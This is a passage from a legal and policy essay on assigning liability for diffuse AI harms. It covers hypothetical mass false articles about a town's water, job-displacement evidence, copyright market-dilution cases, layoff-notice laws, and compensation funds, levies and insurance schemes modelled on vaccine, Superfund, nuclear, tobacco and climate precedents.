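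By the same reasoning, a plaintiff who sues an AI developer in federal court has to connect the developer's model to an article that she read or that reached her through others. *Murthy* would be less of an obstacle if she had traced the article to the model and wanted damages for a past injury. The plaintiffs in *Murthy* wanted a court order against future pressure, so they also had to show that the pressure was likely to recur.

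### A town and 1,000 false articles

Suppose several AI models write 1,000 articles falsely claiming that the tap water in the American town of Eastfield causes cancer, and 50 of the articles also say that the manager of the water plant hid the test results. Some residents start drinking from an untreated spring, and 240 of them get a stomach infection. In a similar town without the articles, 60 people would have been ill, so the articles probably caused 180 of the cases. At $10,000 per case, the damage is $1.8 million. Other residents buy water filters they don't need, and the town spends $400,000 on extra tests and letters to reassure people.

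At first nobody knows which models wrote the articles. The manager can sue the people who posted the accusations, if she can find them, but not a developer. The ill residents can probably show that the articles as a group caused their illnesses, since the articles account for 180 of the 240 cases, or 75%, but they still can't name a developer. The hunters' rule won't help unless they can prove that every developer they sue was careless and that the one responsible is among them. Market share liability would require sales or usage figures for models that may carry very different risks.

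Then provenance tools identify the source of 600 articles. Developer A's models wrote 300, B's wrote 200 and C's wrote 100. The other 400 carry no watermark and match no company's logs.

This is a clear improvement for the manager. If the tools also identify 60% of the articles that name her, she can link 30 of them to a developer. She still has to prove that the developer was at fault.

The ill residents' prospects depend on what they remember. A woman who can point to the one article that persuaded her has a 60% chance of learning which company's model wrote it. A man who read ten articles will almost certainly be able to trace at least one to a company's model, but his is a case of mixed contribution, and the traced articles may not have been enough to persuade him. A resident who remembers only "something online" can rely only on the developers' overall shares. The largest is A's 30%,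 so under the ordinary test she loses against every developer.

If a court finds all three developers at fault and is willing to divide the $1.8 million by share, it could measure each share by the number of articles or by the number of times people read them. The table assumes that a popular account shared one of B's articles, giving B 48% of all readings.

| Source | Articles | Pays by articles | Share of readings | Pays by readings |
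|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 300 | $540,000 | 6% | $108,000 |
| B | 200 | $360,000 | 48% | $864,000 |
| C | 100 | $180,000 | 6% | $108,000 |
| Unidentified | 400 | Nobody pays $720,000 | 40% | Nobody pays $720,000 |

Dividing liability by readings makes B pay for the popularity of an account it didn't control. A California court might not reach the question of how to divide liability, because 60% could fall short of a "substantial share" of the market.

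A could also argue that its customers would have used another model, and there is some evidence for this. OpenAI reports that a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the user's later reports suggest that the campaign went ahead without it. Some operators also combine models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a Russian campaign that used ChatGPT to write prompts apparently meant for other video models, so one fake could involve models from two developers.

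The tools might help most by revealing who ordered the articles. Suppose the three developers' logs show that a water filter company ordered 500 of the 600 identified articles. The residents now have a defendant that knew the claims were false and wanted people to believe them. It matters much less that several models wrote the articles, because one company ordered at least half of all the articles, and its emails may show that it ordered more. People who bought its filters can sue for fraud, and the manager can sue for defamation. The state can sue for deceptive advertising, since the First Amendment does not protect false advertisements for a product.

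Knowing who wrote the articles helps the town's own claim least, because it does not create a public right to accurate information. The town could try to recover its $400,000 from the filter company, but some states don't let governments charge wrongdoers for ordinary public services.

### How far developers' liability should go

Tone argues that broad liability would lead developers to stop their models from discussing whole subjects, because no company can check every answer its model gives. This is a serious objection in a case like Eastfield's. In 2014 and 2015, people in Flint, Michigan, rightly complained about their tap water while officials insisted it was safe. A developer afraid of lawsuits over tap water might stop its model from writing about the subject at all, and the model would then refuse to help people like Flint's residents as well as the filter company.

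But if developers never pay, people who fell ill bear the losses from precautions that somebody else failed to take. Henderson and colleagues reject both broad immunity and broad liability, and want the law to encourage specific technical safeguards. Without blocking the subject of tap water, a developer can notice that one account has ordered hundreds of articles with invented test results. Tone accepts that repeated warnings could make a harm more foreseeable, but thinks courts should still hesitate to recognize a duty.

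The case for liability is strongest against a developer that kept serving a customer after it knew, or had clear warning, that the customer was producing invented facts in bulk. Such a rule would not cover ordinary questions or honest mistakes. But it might encourage developers not to look, so it would work better with a duty to investigate credible complaints. If the filter company ran an open-weight model on its own computers, the rule would not help the residents, who would have to sue the filter company itself.

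## Job losses from AI: what is measured and whether the law counts it as a wrong

Someone who loses her job knows who dismissed her, so she can name at least one possible defendant. Proving that AI was the reason is harder, and a graduate whom nobody hires may never learn that a job she might have had has disappeared. The larger difficulty is that the law does not normally treat losing work to a cheaper competitor as a wrong.

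### What payroll records show

The best-known evidence comes from the records of ADP, which runs payrolls for many American employers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) uses these records to follow employment by age and occupation since November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. It divides occupations into five groups by how much of the work AI could do, then compares the two most exposed groups with the other three.

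*No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, an August 2026 update by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, shows that between 2022 and June 2026 employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the exposed occupations and grew by about 10% in the others. The exposed occupations therefore employed 19% fewer young people than if they had kept pace (89 rather than 110 for every 100 in 2022), compared with a 15% shortfall in the data to July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and the economists see no widespread job loss across the economy.

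Most of the shortfall seems to come from employers hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. Nobody can name the people who would otherwise have got those jobs, just as nobody can name the applicants a biased hiring tool wrongly rejected.

The economists call these patterns descriptive and say they cannot yet tell how much AI contributed to them. Three findings suggest that it did contribute. The gap kept widening after interest rates peaked, and it remains when the economists exclude technology firms. It is also concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to automate tasks, while employment is flat or rising in those where AI mostly assists workers.

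A defendant's expert would raise several contrary facts. The gap shrinks once the economists account for education, and part of it opened before generative AI was widely used. It is also larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. When the economists adjust for changes in each firm's overall hiring, the results depend more on how they set up the calculation.

### Studies that find little effect

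Just before the first version of *Canaries* appeared, researchers at the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank, compared unemployment among workers with more and less exposure to AI. Noahpinion's *AI and jobs, again* reports that three of their five exposure measures showed no detectable difference, while two showed a gap of 0.2 or 0.3 percentage points. These findings are compatible with the payroll result, because a large change among 22- to 25-year-olds has little effect on the unemployment rate for workers of all ages, and a graduate who goes back to university instead of looking for work does not count as unemployed.

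*Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) tests the hiring explanation with the monthly government survey behind the official unemployment rate. In the base period, about 2.65% of young people without jobs moved into the most exposed occupations each month. Relative to the rate for workers aged 30 to 49, that rate has since changed by only 0.03 percentage points. But the standard error is 0.4 points, so the survey could easily have missed a 25% fall in the rate.

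Other researchers have found reduced hiring of young people in jobs exposed to AI in both the US and the UK, according to the Stanford institute SIEPR. The evidence that such a gap exists is therefore fairly good, though the evidence that AI caused it is weaker. Nobody has yet shown a large effect on total employment.

### The 208,000 layoffs

*Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs economists counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI from May 2023 through October 2026, or about 5,000 a month. The count includes only announced cuts for which the company gave AI as the reason, so it leaves out hiring freezes and teams that shrink as people leave. Using its own model, Goldman estimated a net loss of about 11,000 jobs a month in affected industries as of June.

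The count could also be too high, because a company may prefer to blame AI rather than weak sales. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that tracks layoffs, recorded 38,579 cuts blamed on AI in May 2026 and 1,265 in October. AI did not get worse over those five months, so the drop may reflect a few large announcements in May or a change in what companies choose to say. Andy Challenger of that firm has argued that the money for some jobs goes to AI whether or not AI does the work. A company that cuts staff to pay for data centers may therefore cite AI truthfully, even though AI has not taken over the work of those employees.

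Goldman's economists found that workers aged 35 and over suffer most after a layoff from an AI-exposed job, and that finding a new job takes about five weeks longer (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*). *Canaries* found the harm among young workers. Both findings can be right, because *Canaries* measures how many people have jobs, while Goldman looked at what happens to people who lose one.

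### What an exposure score measures

The exposure scores in *Canaries* come from Eloundou and colleagues, who broke each occupation into tasks and rated whether a language model could cut the time each task takes by at least half. Suppose a copywriter's job consists of ten equally important tasks. A model could save that much time on four of them by itself, and on another two with extra software built around it. If those two count half, the job's score is 0.5.

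This calculation does not refer to any particular developer's model. Copywriting would score 0.5 regardless of how many advertisements Claude wrote. An economist who compares high-scoring occupations with low-scoring ones therefore estimates the effect of AI in general, along with anything else that affected the same occupations at the same time.

Isolating one model's effect on jobs would require finding employers who lost access to it for reasons unrelated to their hiring plans. Most of them would probably switch to another model within days, so the comparison would measure the effect of losing one supplier among many, which may be close to zero.

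### Could usage data divide the loss?

Records of how people use each model seem a better basis for shares of liability. The Anthropic Economic Index, published since February 2025, sorts samples of Claude conversations by the work task they resemble. It also separates conversations in which the user hands over a task from those in which the user and Claude work on it together.

That distinction would matter a great deal. Suppose AI has eliminated 10,000 customer service jobs, and two developers, A and B, supply all the models. A's model handles 60% of customer conversations, but human agents supervise 90% of those. B's model handles the other 40%, and 75% of those involve no human.

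| Basis for the division | Jobs attributed to A | Jobs attributed to B |
|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 6,000 | 4,000 |
| Conversations without a human | 1,667 | 8,333 |
| Same, counting only jobs that would exist without that developer | 167 | 833 |

The last row assumes that if either developer had refused this business, its customers would have moved 90% of the automated work to the other developer. As with the false articles, usage data can't show what that percentage would be.

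A court would also need comparable records from every developer, but Anthropic's index covers only its own products. Private copies of open-weight models leave no such records.

Job losses also depend on what each employer does with the time a model saves, which makes usage an even weaker measure of them. Suppose two insurers each employ 1,000 agents and use the same model, which saves 30% of the agents' time. One dismisses 300 agents, while the other keeps everyone and answers calls faster. The developer's records would be identical for both companies, even though only the first cut jobs.

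*AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that companies have historically saved layoffs from automation for downturns. A model adopted in 2026 might therefore lead to dismissals in a recession years later, when the company may have already changed models twice.

Some job losses would not appear in anyone's AI usage records. For example, translators at an agency that refuses to use AI could lose their jobs if the agency closes because rivals used AI to cut their prices.

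### Why a perfect share would not create a claim

In 1410 two schoolmasters in Gloucester sued a rival who had opened a school nearby. They had charged each pupil 40 pence a quarter and could now get only 12. The English court held that they had no claim, because the rival had done nothing unlawful by competing. American law follows the same principle, with exceptions for dishonest methods and, in some states, for spite. In 1909 Minnesota's highest court let a barber sue a banker who had allegedly opened a rival barbershop purely to ruin him. An AI developer that sells a model to make money has an ordinary competitive motive, so the spite exception would not apply.

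A worker replaced by software has little legal basis for suing her employer or the software's developer. Most American employees work "at will", so their employer can dismiss them for any reason the law doesn't specifically forbid, and it doesn't forbid replacing them with software. She could accuse the developer of interfering with her employment, but she would have to show that it did something improper, such as lying to her employer, and not just that it sold her employer a useful product.

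Negligence law does not cover job losses from AI either. In December 1997 part of a wall fell from a Manhattan office tower, and the city closed 15 blocks of Madison Avenue for about two weeks. A nearby delicatessen had to close for five weeks. New York's highest court ruled in 2001 that the building's owner and managers owed no duty to businesses that had lost only income, even if carelessness had caused the collapse. The judges saw no sensible way to limit liability, because if the delicatessen could sue, so could its suppliers, and then the suppliers' own suppliers.

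Some courts make exceptions where the defendant could foresee exactly who would lose money. New Jersey's Supreme Court did so in 1985 for an airline that had to leave its terminal after a chemical leak from a nearby rail car. A developer that advertises a model as a replacement for translators can also foresee who will suffer. But the airline could point to a careless spill, and it is hard to say what the developer did carelessly, since the model displaces more translators the better it works.

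A judge could accept an economist's proof that model A caused 27% of copywriting job losses and still dismiss the copywriters' case.

### Should the law change?

One argument for changing the law is that a developer and its customers gain from automation while a small group of workers bears much of the loss. If the developer had to compensate those workers, it would sell the model only for uses whose benefits exceed their losses. The old rule also developed for rivals who took one another's customers a few at a time, whereas every office in an industry can adopt a model within months.

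The reply is that a lost wage, unlike a polluted well, usually comes with a gain to someone else. Suppose a retailer pays its copywriters $100,000 a year, and a model can do the same work for $20,000. The retailer saves $80,000 a year and may pass some of that on to customers through lower prices. If the copywriters find other work that pays $60,000, they lose $40,000 a year, which leaves a net gain of $40,000.

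If the developer had to pay the $40,000, it could raise its price to $60,000 and the retailer would still switch, so the payment might do little damage. But if a court awarded the full $100,000 in lost wages, the model would cost $120,000. At that price the retailer would keep its copywriters, and the gain from switching would disappear.

The strength of this reply depends on what happens to the workers. If the copywriters found no other work, they would lose more than the retailer saved. The gains also rarely go to the people who bear the losses. According to Lichtenberg, Goldman estimates that construction jobs tied to data centers are 319,000 above their normal trend since 2022, but a 50-year-old graphic designer is unlikely to take one, and the work ends when the building is finished.

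The reply is a stronger argument against a general right to sue over displacement than against compensation. For each of thousands of workers, a court would have to work out her new earnings and exclude losses she would have suffered anyway. If society wants to share the gains with those who lose, it can use taxes and aid to displaced workers, which don't require those findings.

### Rights that make displacement count

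Displacement can matter in court when the defendant has also violated a right. An employer that uses automation as a pretext for dismissing older staff breaks discrimination law. Union members may have a right to negotiate before they are replaced. In 1964 the US Supreme Court upheld an order that a company rehire maintenance workers with back pay, because the company had contracted out their work without bargaining with their union.

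These claims are against an employer. Copyright is the main right that displaced people have tried to use against AI developers.

In Montgomery-Reeves (2026), *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, a federal appeals court ruled against ROSS, a startup that had used copied material to build a rival to the legal research service Westlaw. Westlaw's editors write headnotes, which are short summaries of the legal points in judges' opinions. ROSS trained its search engine on about 25,000 memos, in which the trial judge found 2,243 copied headnotes. ROSS advertised itself as an alternative to Westlaw, and some law firms switched. If ROSS had written its own training material, Westlaw would have had no legal claim over the loss of those customers.

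That case involved one copier and one victim. Authors whose books helped to train many models face something closer to a diffuse harm.

### *Kadrey v. Meta* and market dilution

Thirteen authors, including the comedian Sarah Silverman, sued Meta for downloading their books from pirate libraries and using them to train its Llama models. Copying a whole book is normally unlawful unless it qualifies as fair use, a defense that depends largely on the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market for the original. In June 2025, in *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.*, a federal judge in California ruled for Meta but described an argument that might have won the case for the plaintiffs (Chhabria, 2025).

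The authors had relied on two other theories. The first was that Llama could reproduce their text, but neither side's expert got it to produce more than 50 words of any of their books. The second was that Meta had deprived them of license fees for training. Chhabria rejected this as circular, since every copier could have paid a fee, and counting the lost fee as market harm would favor the author in every case.

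The stronger theory was market dilution. A model trained on romance novels can produce thousands of new ones that copy nobody's text but still take readers from human authors. Chhabria thought that famous writers would lose little, and that the harm would fall on lesser-known authors and perhaps on the next Agatha Christie, who might never sell enough books to keep writing.

Chhabria's test isolates the part of this harm that comes from the copying by comparing the actual market with one in which language models exist but have not trained on copyrighted books. Suppose human authors would sell 100,000 romance novels a year without AI, 80,000 if models had trained only on books that are free to use, and 65,000 in the actual market. Of the 35,000 lost sales, the test counts only 15,000, because the other 20,000 are lost to lawful competition.

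The authors lost because they had offered almost no evidence of dilution. Chhabria listed what was missing:

- whether Llama itself could write such books, or soon would
- whether those books competed with the authors' own, such as Silverman's memoir
- how many sales this competition cost them
- how much worse the competition was because Meta had trained on copyrighted books

Meta, by contrast, had an expert who found no effect on the authors' sales in the period shortly after Llama 3's release. Chhabria stressed that the ruling bound only these thirteen authors and predicted others with better evidence would often win.

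For diffuse harm, the most useful part of the fair use test is that it considers what would happen if many companies copied in the same way. Suppose that if Meta alone had left the books out of its training data, human authors would have sold only 500 more novels, because other models had trained on the books too. Meta could argue under a but-for test that it caused only those 500 lost sales, but a court applying the fair use test can consider all 15,000, so Meta gains little by arguing that its rivals would have done the same damage. The authors do have to show that Llama can write competing books, but not how many of the books on sale it wrote.

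Copyright law also makes damages easier to determine. An author who registered a book in time can ask for statutory damages, normally $750 to $30,000 per work, without proving lost sales. The court needs to know whose books the company copied, and the company's training records can show that.

Most displaced workers still could not use this route. A staff copywriter's employer usually owns the copyright in what she writes at work, so if a developer trained a model on her advertisements and the model then replaced her, any compensation would go to the company that dismissed her. A customer service agent may have no copyrighted work at all. If no developer copied an author's books, she has no claim either, even if she has lost all her readers to AI novels.

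### Judges and critics divide over dilution

Two days before *Kadrey*, Judge Alsup of the same court rejected this kind of harm in *Bartz v. Anthropic*. Alsup compared training a model to teaching schoolchildren to write well, which also leads to more competing books. Chhabria replied in *Kadrey* that no schoolchild can produce countless books with almost no effort. Fenwick's *Two Federal Courts Rule That Reproduction of Books to Train LLMs* points out that both judges still left developers open to other copyright claims.

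Chhabria's reply is persuasive about how much harm there is, but less persuasive about what kind of harm it is. If a new romance novel copies no protected text, it affects an older one in the same way whether a student or a model wrote it. The best answer is that the legal question is about the earlier act of copying. A company that copies a book without permission has to justify doing so, and it is fair to consider how that practice affects authors.

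The appeals court in the ROSS case did not settle the matter. It noted that ROSS's software only returned passages from existing judicial opinions and created nothing new. Before the ruling, Bloomberg Industry Group's *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue* (2026) reported the view that dilution didn't really apply to ROSS. The decision helps authors by showing that training can fail the fair use test, but a novelist can't show that Llama directly replaces her book the way ROSS was meant to replace Westlaw.

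The next important ruling may come from New York, where authors and news publishers are suing OpenAI and Microsoft. Outside groups and experts filed 56 briefs, at least 44 of which discuss dilution, according to *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation* (Kang, 2026). Publishers fear losing revenue and visibility to a flood of AI books. The Authors Alliance, for which Kang writes, calls dilution "ordinary competition" and warns that a rule made for AI would be applied beyond it. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argues that the *Bridgerton* author has no right to keep other romances off the market.

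Music publishers are suing Anthropic in California over song lyrics. At a hearing in October 2026, the judge seemed open to Anthropic's fair use defense (Law360, *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*). But at a later hearing, the judge called Anthropic's arguments "slippery" (Law360, *'I Can't Get An Answer'*).

### Notice of mass layoffs

Workers do have one right that doesn't depend on who or what replaced them, so they don't have to prove that AI was involved. The WARN Act, a 1988 federal law, generally requires companies with at least 100 employees to give 60 days' notice of a plant closing or mass layoff. A mass layoff usually means that one site loses at least 50 workers who make up at least a third of its staff, or at least 500 workers whatever their share. An employer that gives no notice can owe each worker up to 60 days of pay and benefits. For someone earning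 $1,000 a week, the maximum pay is about $8,600.

In March 2025 New York State began requiring employers to say, on the form they file under its own, stricter law, whether "technological innovation or automation" is a reason for the layoffs. Those that answer yes must name the technology, such as AI or robots. No employer answered yes in the first few months. The layoffs may have had other causes, but employers also had little to gain from admitting to automation. Employers do not have to say whose model they used, so even an honest answer would not help to divide responsibility among developers.

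Notice laws also don't cover the change that shows up most clearly in the payroll data, because a company that stops hiring graduates has nobody to notify. A bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced in November 2025 would require large companies to report to the Department of Labor the jobs they cut or decided not to fill because of AI.

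## Levies, funds and insurance that pay without proof of source

A fund could pay a copywriter who has no legal claim against anyone, or a sick resident of Eastfield who cannot say whose model misled him. Legislatures have set up funds for other injuries that lawsuits handled badly. Each fund requires only some of the proof that a court would demand.

### Vaccine injuries

Congress created the Vaccine Injury Compensation Program in 1986 as a no-fault alternative to lawsuits, according to American Action Forum's *The Vaccine Injury Compensation Program*. A tax on each dose pays for the program. The tax is 75 cents for each disease the vaccine prevents, so a combined measles, mumps and rubella shot is taxed $2.25.

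A petitioner must show that she received a covered vaccine. If she then suffered an injury on an official list within a set time, such as a severe allergic reaction within four hours of a tetanus shot, the program presumes that the vaccine caused it. For other injuries she must prove the link herself, as PolicyRisk's *Fresh Batch of Vaccine Injury Claims Hits Federal List* (2026) explains. She does not have to show that anyone was careless or identify the company that made the dose, which the family in *Shackil* could not do.

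HRSA (2026), the federal agency that runs the program, counts 26,670 decided petitions since 1988. About half succeeded, and the program has paid roughly $5.6 billion, or about $420,000 for each successful petition.

A separate program covers treatments used in emergencies, including COVID-19 vaccines for much of the pandemic. Its applicants also do not have to name the manufacturer, but they have no comparable presumption for most injuries and must file within a year. By June 2026, the program had decided 8,004 claims and found 149 eligible, or about 2%, according to HRSA's *Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP) Data* (2026). Late filing and missing records explain some of the gap between the two programs. Still, a fund that does not require people to name the manufacturer can pay very few of them because they must also prove that the product caused the injury.

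The list of presumed injuries works because a severe allergic reaction soon after a vaccination rarely has another cause, whereas most injuries from false articles could have other causes.

### Polluted land and radiation

The 1980 Superfund law makes four groups pay to clean up land contaminated by hazardous waste: a site's current owners and operators, those who owned or ran it when the dumping happened, companies that sent waste there, and some of the haulers who took it. The government has to show that a company belongs to one of these groups and that the site contains the kind of waste the company sent. It does not have to prove carelessness or show whose waste leaked. Liability is joint and several, meaning one company can be made to pay for the whole cleanup, unless it can show a reasonable basis for dividing the harm.

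Superfund relied on taxes on oil and chemicals for sites where nobody can pay. Congress let the taxes lapse at the end of 1995 and restored them in 2022 and 2023. The chemical tax now ranges from 44 cents to $9.74 a ton depending on the chemical, but companies that make the same chemical pay the same rate no matter how carefully they store their waste. Superfund does not compensate neighbors who became ill.

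The Radiation Exposure Compensation Act of 1990 uses taxpayers' money to compensate sick people. People who lived downwind of the Nevada nuclear tests qualify by proving that they lived in a listed area during a listed period and later developed a listed cancer. They do not have to prove that fallout caused the cancer. By the time the program expired in 2024, it had paid more than $2.6 billion on more than 40,000 claims. Congress revived it in July 2025, extended it to more places and raised the payment for downwind residents from $50,000 to $100,000.

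This design would suit Eastfield, where nobody can tell which 180 of the 240 infections the articles caused. A fund could pay each of the 240 people $7,500, and the total of $1.8 million would equal the damage. Somebody would still have to show that the articles caused an outbreak.

### Pooled nuclear insurance

American nuclear plants carry two layers of insurance under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. The first is a private policy of $500 million for each site, provided by a pool of insurers. If an accident costs more, the owners of every large commercial reactor must contribute up to about $158 million per reactor, wherever the accident happened. With more than 90 reactors, this second layer comes to roughly $15 billion.

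Victims of a nuclear accident must prove that it injured them, but they don't have to work out whether the plant's operator or a supplier was to blame, because the same insurance covers both. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the insurance pool paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs.

The nuclear scheme was not designed for harms of unknown source, since it is clear which reactor had an accident. But AI policy could borrow its second layer, under which reactor owners may have to pay for a rival's accident. This gives them a reason to care how the rival runs its plant, and after Three Mile Island the industry set up an institute to inspect its members' reactors.

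### The tobacco settlement

In November 1998 the four largest American cigarette companies settled claims by 46 states for the cost of treating sick smokers. The companies were expected to pay about $206 billion over the first 25 years, and their payments continue for as long as they sell cigarettes in the United States.

Each year's total payment rises with inflation and falls if cigarette sales fall. The companies divide most of it by their current shares of the market, so a company with half the sales pays about half. The states didn't have to prove anything, including which brand a patient smoked, because the companies agreed to pay. Individual smokers got nothing from the settlement but kept their right to sue.

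Current market share is an odd measure of past harm. A company that doubled its sales in 2010 pays more, though those new sales did not cause the illnesses of people who were already sick in 1998. In practice the tobacco settlement works like a cigarette tax, and the biggest companies raised prices by 45 cents a pack almost immediately.

The states also had to stop other manufacturers from undercutting the companies that had signed. Smaller companies that joined early pay only on sales above roughly their old level. Companies that don't join must put a similar sum per cigarette into an account for future claims. A levy on AI developers would need a rule like this for companies that refuse to take part.

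### How New York and Vermont count emissions

New York and Vermont passed laws in 2024 that charge fossil fuel companies for the cost of adapting to climate change. Both laws apply to companies responsible for more than a billion metric tons of greenhouse gases, including what customers released by burning the fuel. New York counts emissions from 2000 to 2024 (Climate Litigation Database, *West Virginia v. James*), and Vermont counts them from 1995 to 2024 (Vermont General Assembly, *Climate Superfund Cost Recovery Program*).

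New York set the total at $75 billion. The statute, as FindLaw reproduces it, makes companies liable regardless of fault. The state would estimate each company's emissions by multiplying the fuel it extracted or refined by standard emissions factors. It would then subtract the first billion tons from each company's figure and divide the $75 billion in proportion to the remaining emissions.

Suppose three companies account for 21 billion, 11 billion and 2 billion tons. Subtracting 1 billion tons from each leaves 20 billion, 10 billion and 1 billion, so they owe about $48.4 billion, $24.2 billion and $2.4 billion. Without the subtraction, the smallest would owe $4.4 billion. A refiner can ask for a reduction if the state has already charged another company for extracting the same oil. This removes one of the double charges that separate climate lawsuits could produce.

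Companies could pay 8% at first and spread the rest over 24 years. If they all chose this schedule, New York would collect $6 billion and then about $2.9 billion a year for projects such as flood defenses. At least 35% of the spending has to benefit disadvantaged communities.

New York divides the $75 billion only among the companies it can legally charge. If the second company in the example had too little connection with the state, the first would owe $71.4 billion and the third $3.6 billion. In *Brown*, California's Supreme Court refused to increase defendants' shares in this way. New York's legislators had an answer in the findings of the State Senate's *S. 2129--B*, where they argued that the 100 largest producers were responsible for far more than $75 billion of the damage.

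Vermont has not set a sum because its treasurer must first estimate the past and future cost of the emissions to the state. That report is due in January 2027, and officials will then have another year to work out what each company owes, according to Insurance Journal's *Climate Cost Report Underway Even as Vermont’s Climate Law Faces Lawsuits* (2025). VTDigger's *Vermont’s climate superfund comes with complications* (2025) reports that the treasurer's office asked for extra time partly because scientists are much better at linking emissions to heat waves than to floods in mountain valleys. Floods are the main expense, causing more than $1 billion in damage in 2023 and 2024.

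The Vermont General Assembly's *Liability of responsible parties* charges each company the state's cost multiplied by the company's share of emissions. The 2024 version appeared to measure that share against all emissions from fuel produced in the period, which would have left absent companies' shares unpaid. A 2025 amendment removed that wording, so it is less clear who would cover those shares. Companies could pay 20% of what they owed at first and 10% in each of the next eight years.

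### Two defeats in court

Both federal courts that have ruled on New York's law have blocked it. On August 31, 2026, Judge Brenda Sannes ruled for 22 states, several business groups and a coal producer, holding that the federal Clean Air Act preempts, or overrides, the state law.

Hodgson Russ' *Federal Court Holds New York Climate Change Superfund Act Preempted* (2026) explains that the ruling rests mainly on a 2021 decision in which the Second Circuit rejected New York City's suit against oil companies. New York State argued that its law was different because it was a statute and sought payment only for past emissions. Judge Sannes found "very little daylight" between the two. A large bill for worldwide emissions could in effect regulate what companies do outside New York, and the Clean Air Act does not let a state do that. The Act does not cover emissions abroad, so Sannes addressed those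 separately and held that charging foreign producers would interfere with the federal government's power over foreign affairs.

On September 23 a second federal judge reached the same result in a suit by the US government, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *United States v. New York*. New York appealed both rulings on October 23.

Vermont's law faces two similar challenges. A federal judge heard arguments in March 2026 and had not ruled by early September, according to Gravel2Gavel's *Federal Court Strikes Down New York’s Climate Superfund Act* (2026). Vermont's chances look poor because, as Hodgson Russ points out, the same Second Circuit decision binds its court. The Supreme Court could change this in *Suncor v. Boulder County*, or it could make matters worse for every state. Winters (2026) interviewed seven lawmakers from five other states for *States want to make Big Oil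 pay for climate harm*. They thought the New York rulings had limited relevance to them, and most still wanted laws of their own.

The state ran into difficulty because it had charged for conduct all over the world in a field that Congress had already regulated. Neither judge objected to dividing the bill by share. A state levy on AI developers could face a similar challenge if Congress passed a broad AI law, especially if the state counted worldwide use. A levy on sales inside the state would be safer.

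### What people propose for AI

Most current proposals are for taxes to help displaced workers, and few people have proposed a fund for victims of false articles. In a May 2025 interview with Axios, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested a "token tax". The government would take perhaps 3% of what a company earns each time someone uses its model and redistribute the money. If the industry earned $50 billion a year, the tax would raise $1.5 billion. Goldman estimates 11,000 net job losses a month, or 132,000 a year, so the tax would provide about $11,000 for each net job lost.

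In October 2025 Anthropic published a list of ideas for responding to AI's economic effects, including taxes on computing or tokens and aid modeled on Trade Adjustment Assistance, a federal program for people who lose their jobs to imports. In September 2025 Senator Mark Kelly had proposed an "AI Horizon Fund," through which leading AI companies would pay for things such as worker training.

To qualify for Trade Adjustment Assistance, groups of workers had to show that foreign trade had contributed importantly to their layoffs. The program stopped accepting new groups in July 2022, after Congress let it lapse. An AI program with the same rule would again require proof of what caused each dismissal. Aid for everyone who loses a job would avoid that requirement but cost more.

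In an October 2025 report, Senator Bernie Sanders called for a "robot tax" on large companies that replace workers. The best argument for such a tax is that American tax law already favors machines over workers. The economists Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo estimated in 2020 that labor was taxed at an effective rate of more than 25%, compared with about 5% for software and equipment. But a tax office would struggle to define automation, because ordinary software such as spreadsheets also replaces clerks.

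American states already use a simpler base, charging employers more unemployment tax when more of their former workers claim benefits. If an insurer dismisses 300 agents, its rate goes up whether AI replaced them or business was bad, so nobody has to prove the cause. But employers pay nothing extra when they use AI instead of hiring graduates.

Proposed legislation has tended to favor lawsuits and reporting. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products and let injured people sue the developers, but it would not create a fund. The Hawley-Warner bill would collect figures on AI job cuts that a fund could use.

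### Compulsory insurance and the unidentified developer

The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed requiring developers to insure against the harm their models could do. Cristian Trout, who studies AI insurance, recommends a version of the nuclear scheme for the most capable models. In 2020 the European Parliament asked for compulsory insurance for operators of high-risk AI systems, with payments of up to €2 million for death or injury. The European Commission left the insurance requirement out of the AI liability law it proposed in 2022 and later withdrew the proposal.

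Liability insurance of this kind makes sure that a liable company can pay. It does not help the cyberattack victims with five suspected developers, because an insurer owes only what its customer owes, and none of the five owes anything until somebody proves the source.

Car insurance shows how to compensate people when no one can identify who harmed them. Every EU country must have a body that compensates people hit by unidentified drivers, and Britain has a similar body funded by all motor insurers. Britain also compensates mesothelioma patients who cannot trace a careless employer or its insurer. Current employers' liability insurers fund these payments in proportion to their market share, even though some never insured the employer responsible.

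Article 8(5) of the EU's Product Liability Directive lets member states compensate victims who get nothing because no business can be held liable, or because the liable business is insolvent or no longer exists. A state may use an existing compensation scheme or set up a new one, preferably without public money. The victim must still have suffered damage from a defective product. The cyberattack victims might qualify if all five models had the same defect, but a translator who lost only income would not.

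### Why a flat levy does not reward safety

Suppose a developer has revenue of $10 billion a year and pays a 1% levy on it, or $100 million. Its model answers 9 billion requests a year, and one answer in a million causes $10,000 of damage that nobody can trace. These 9,000 incidents cause $90 million of damage a year. A $20 million filter would prevent two-thirds of that damage, or $60 million, leaving society $40 million better off. But the levy would still be $100 million because it depends only on revenue, so the developer would lose $20 million by installing the filter.

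A charge that followed the harm would look like this:

charge = number of outputs × chance that an output causes harm × average damage

The developer would owe $90 million without the filter and $30 million with it, and so would gain $40 million by installing it.

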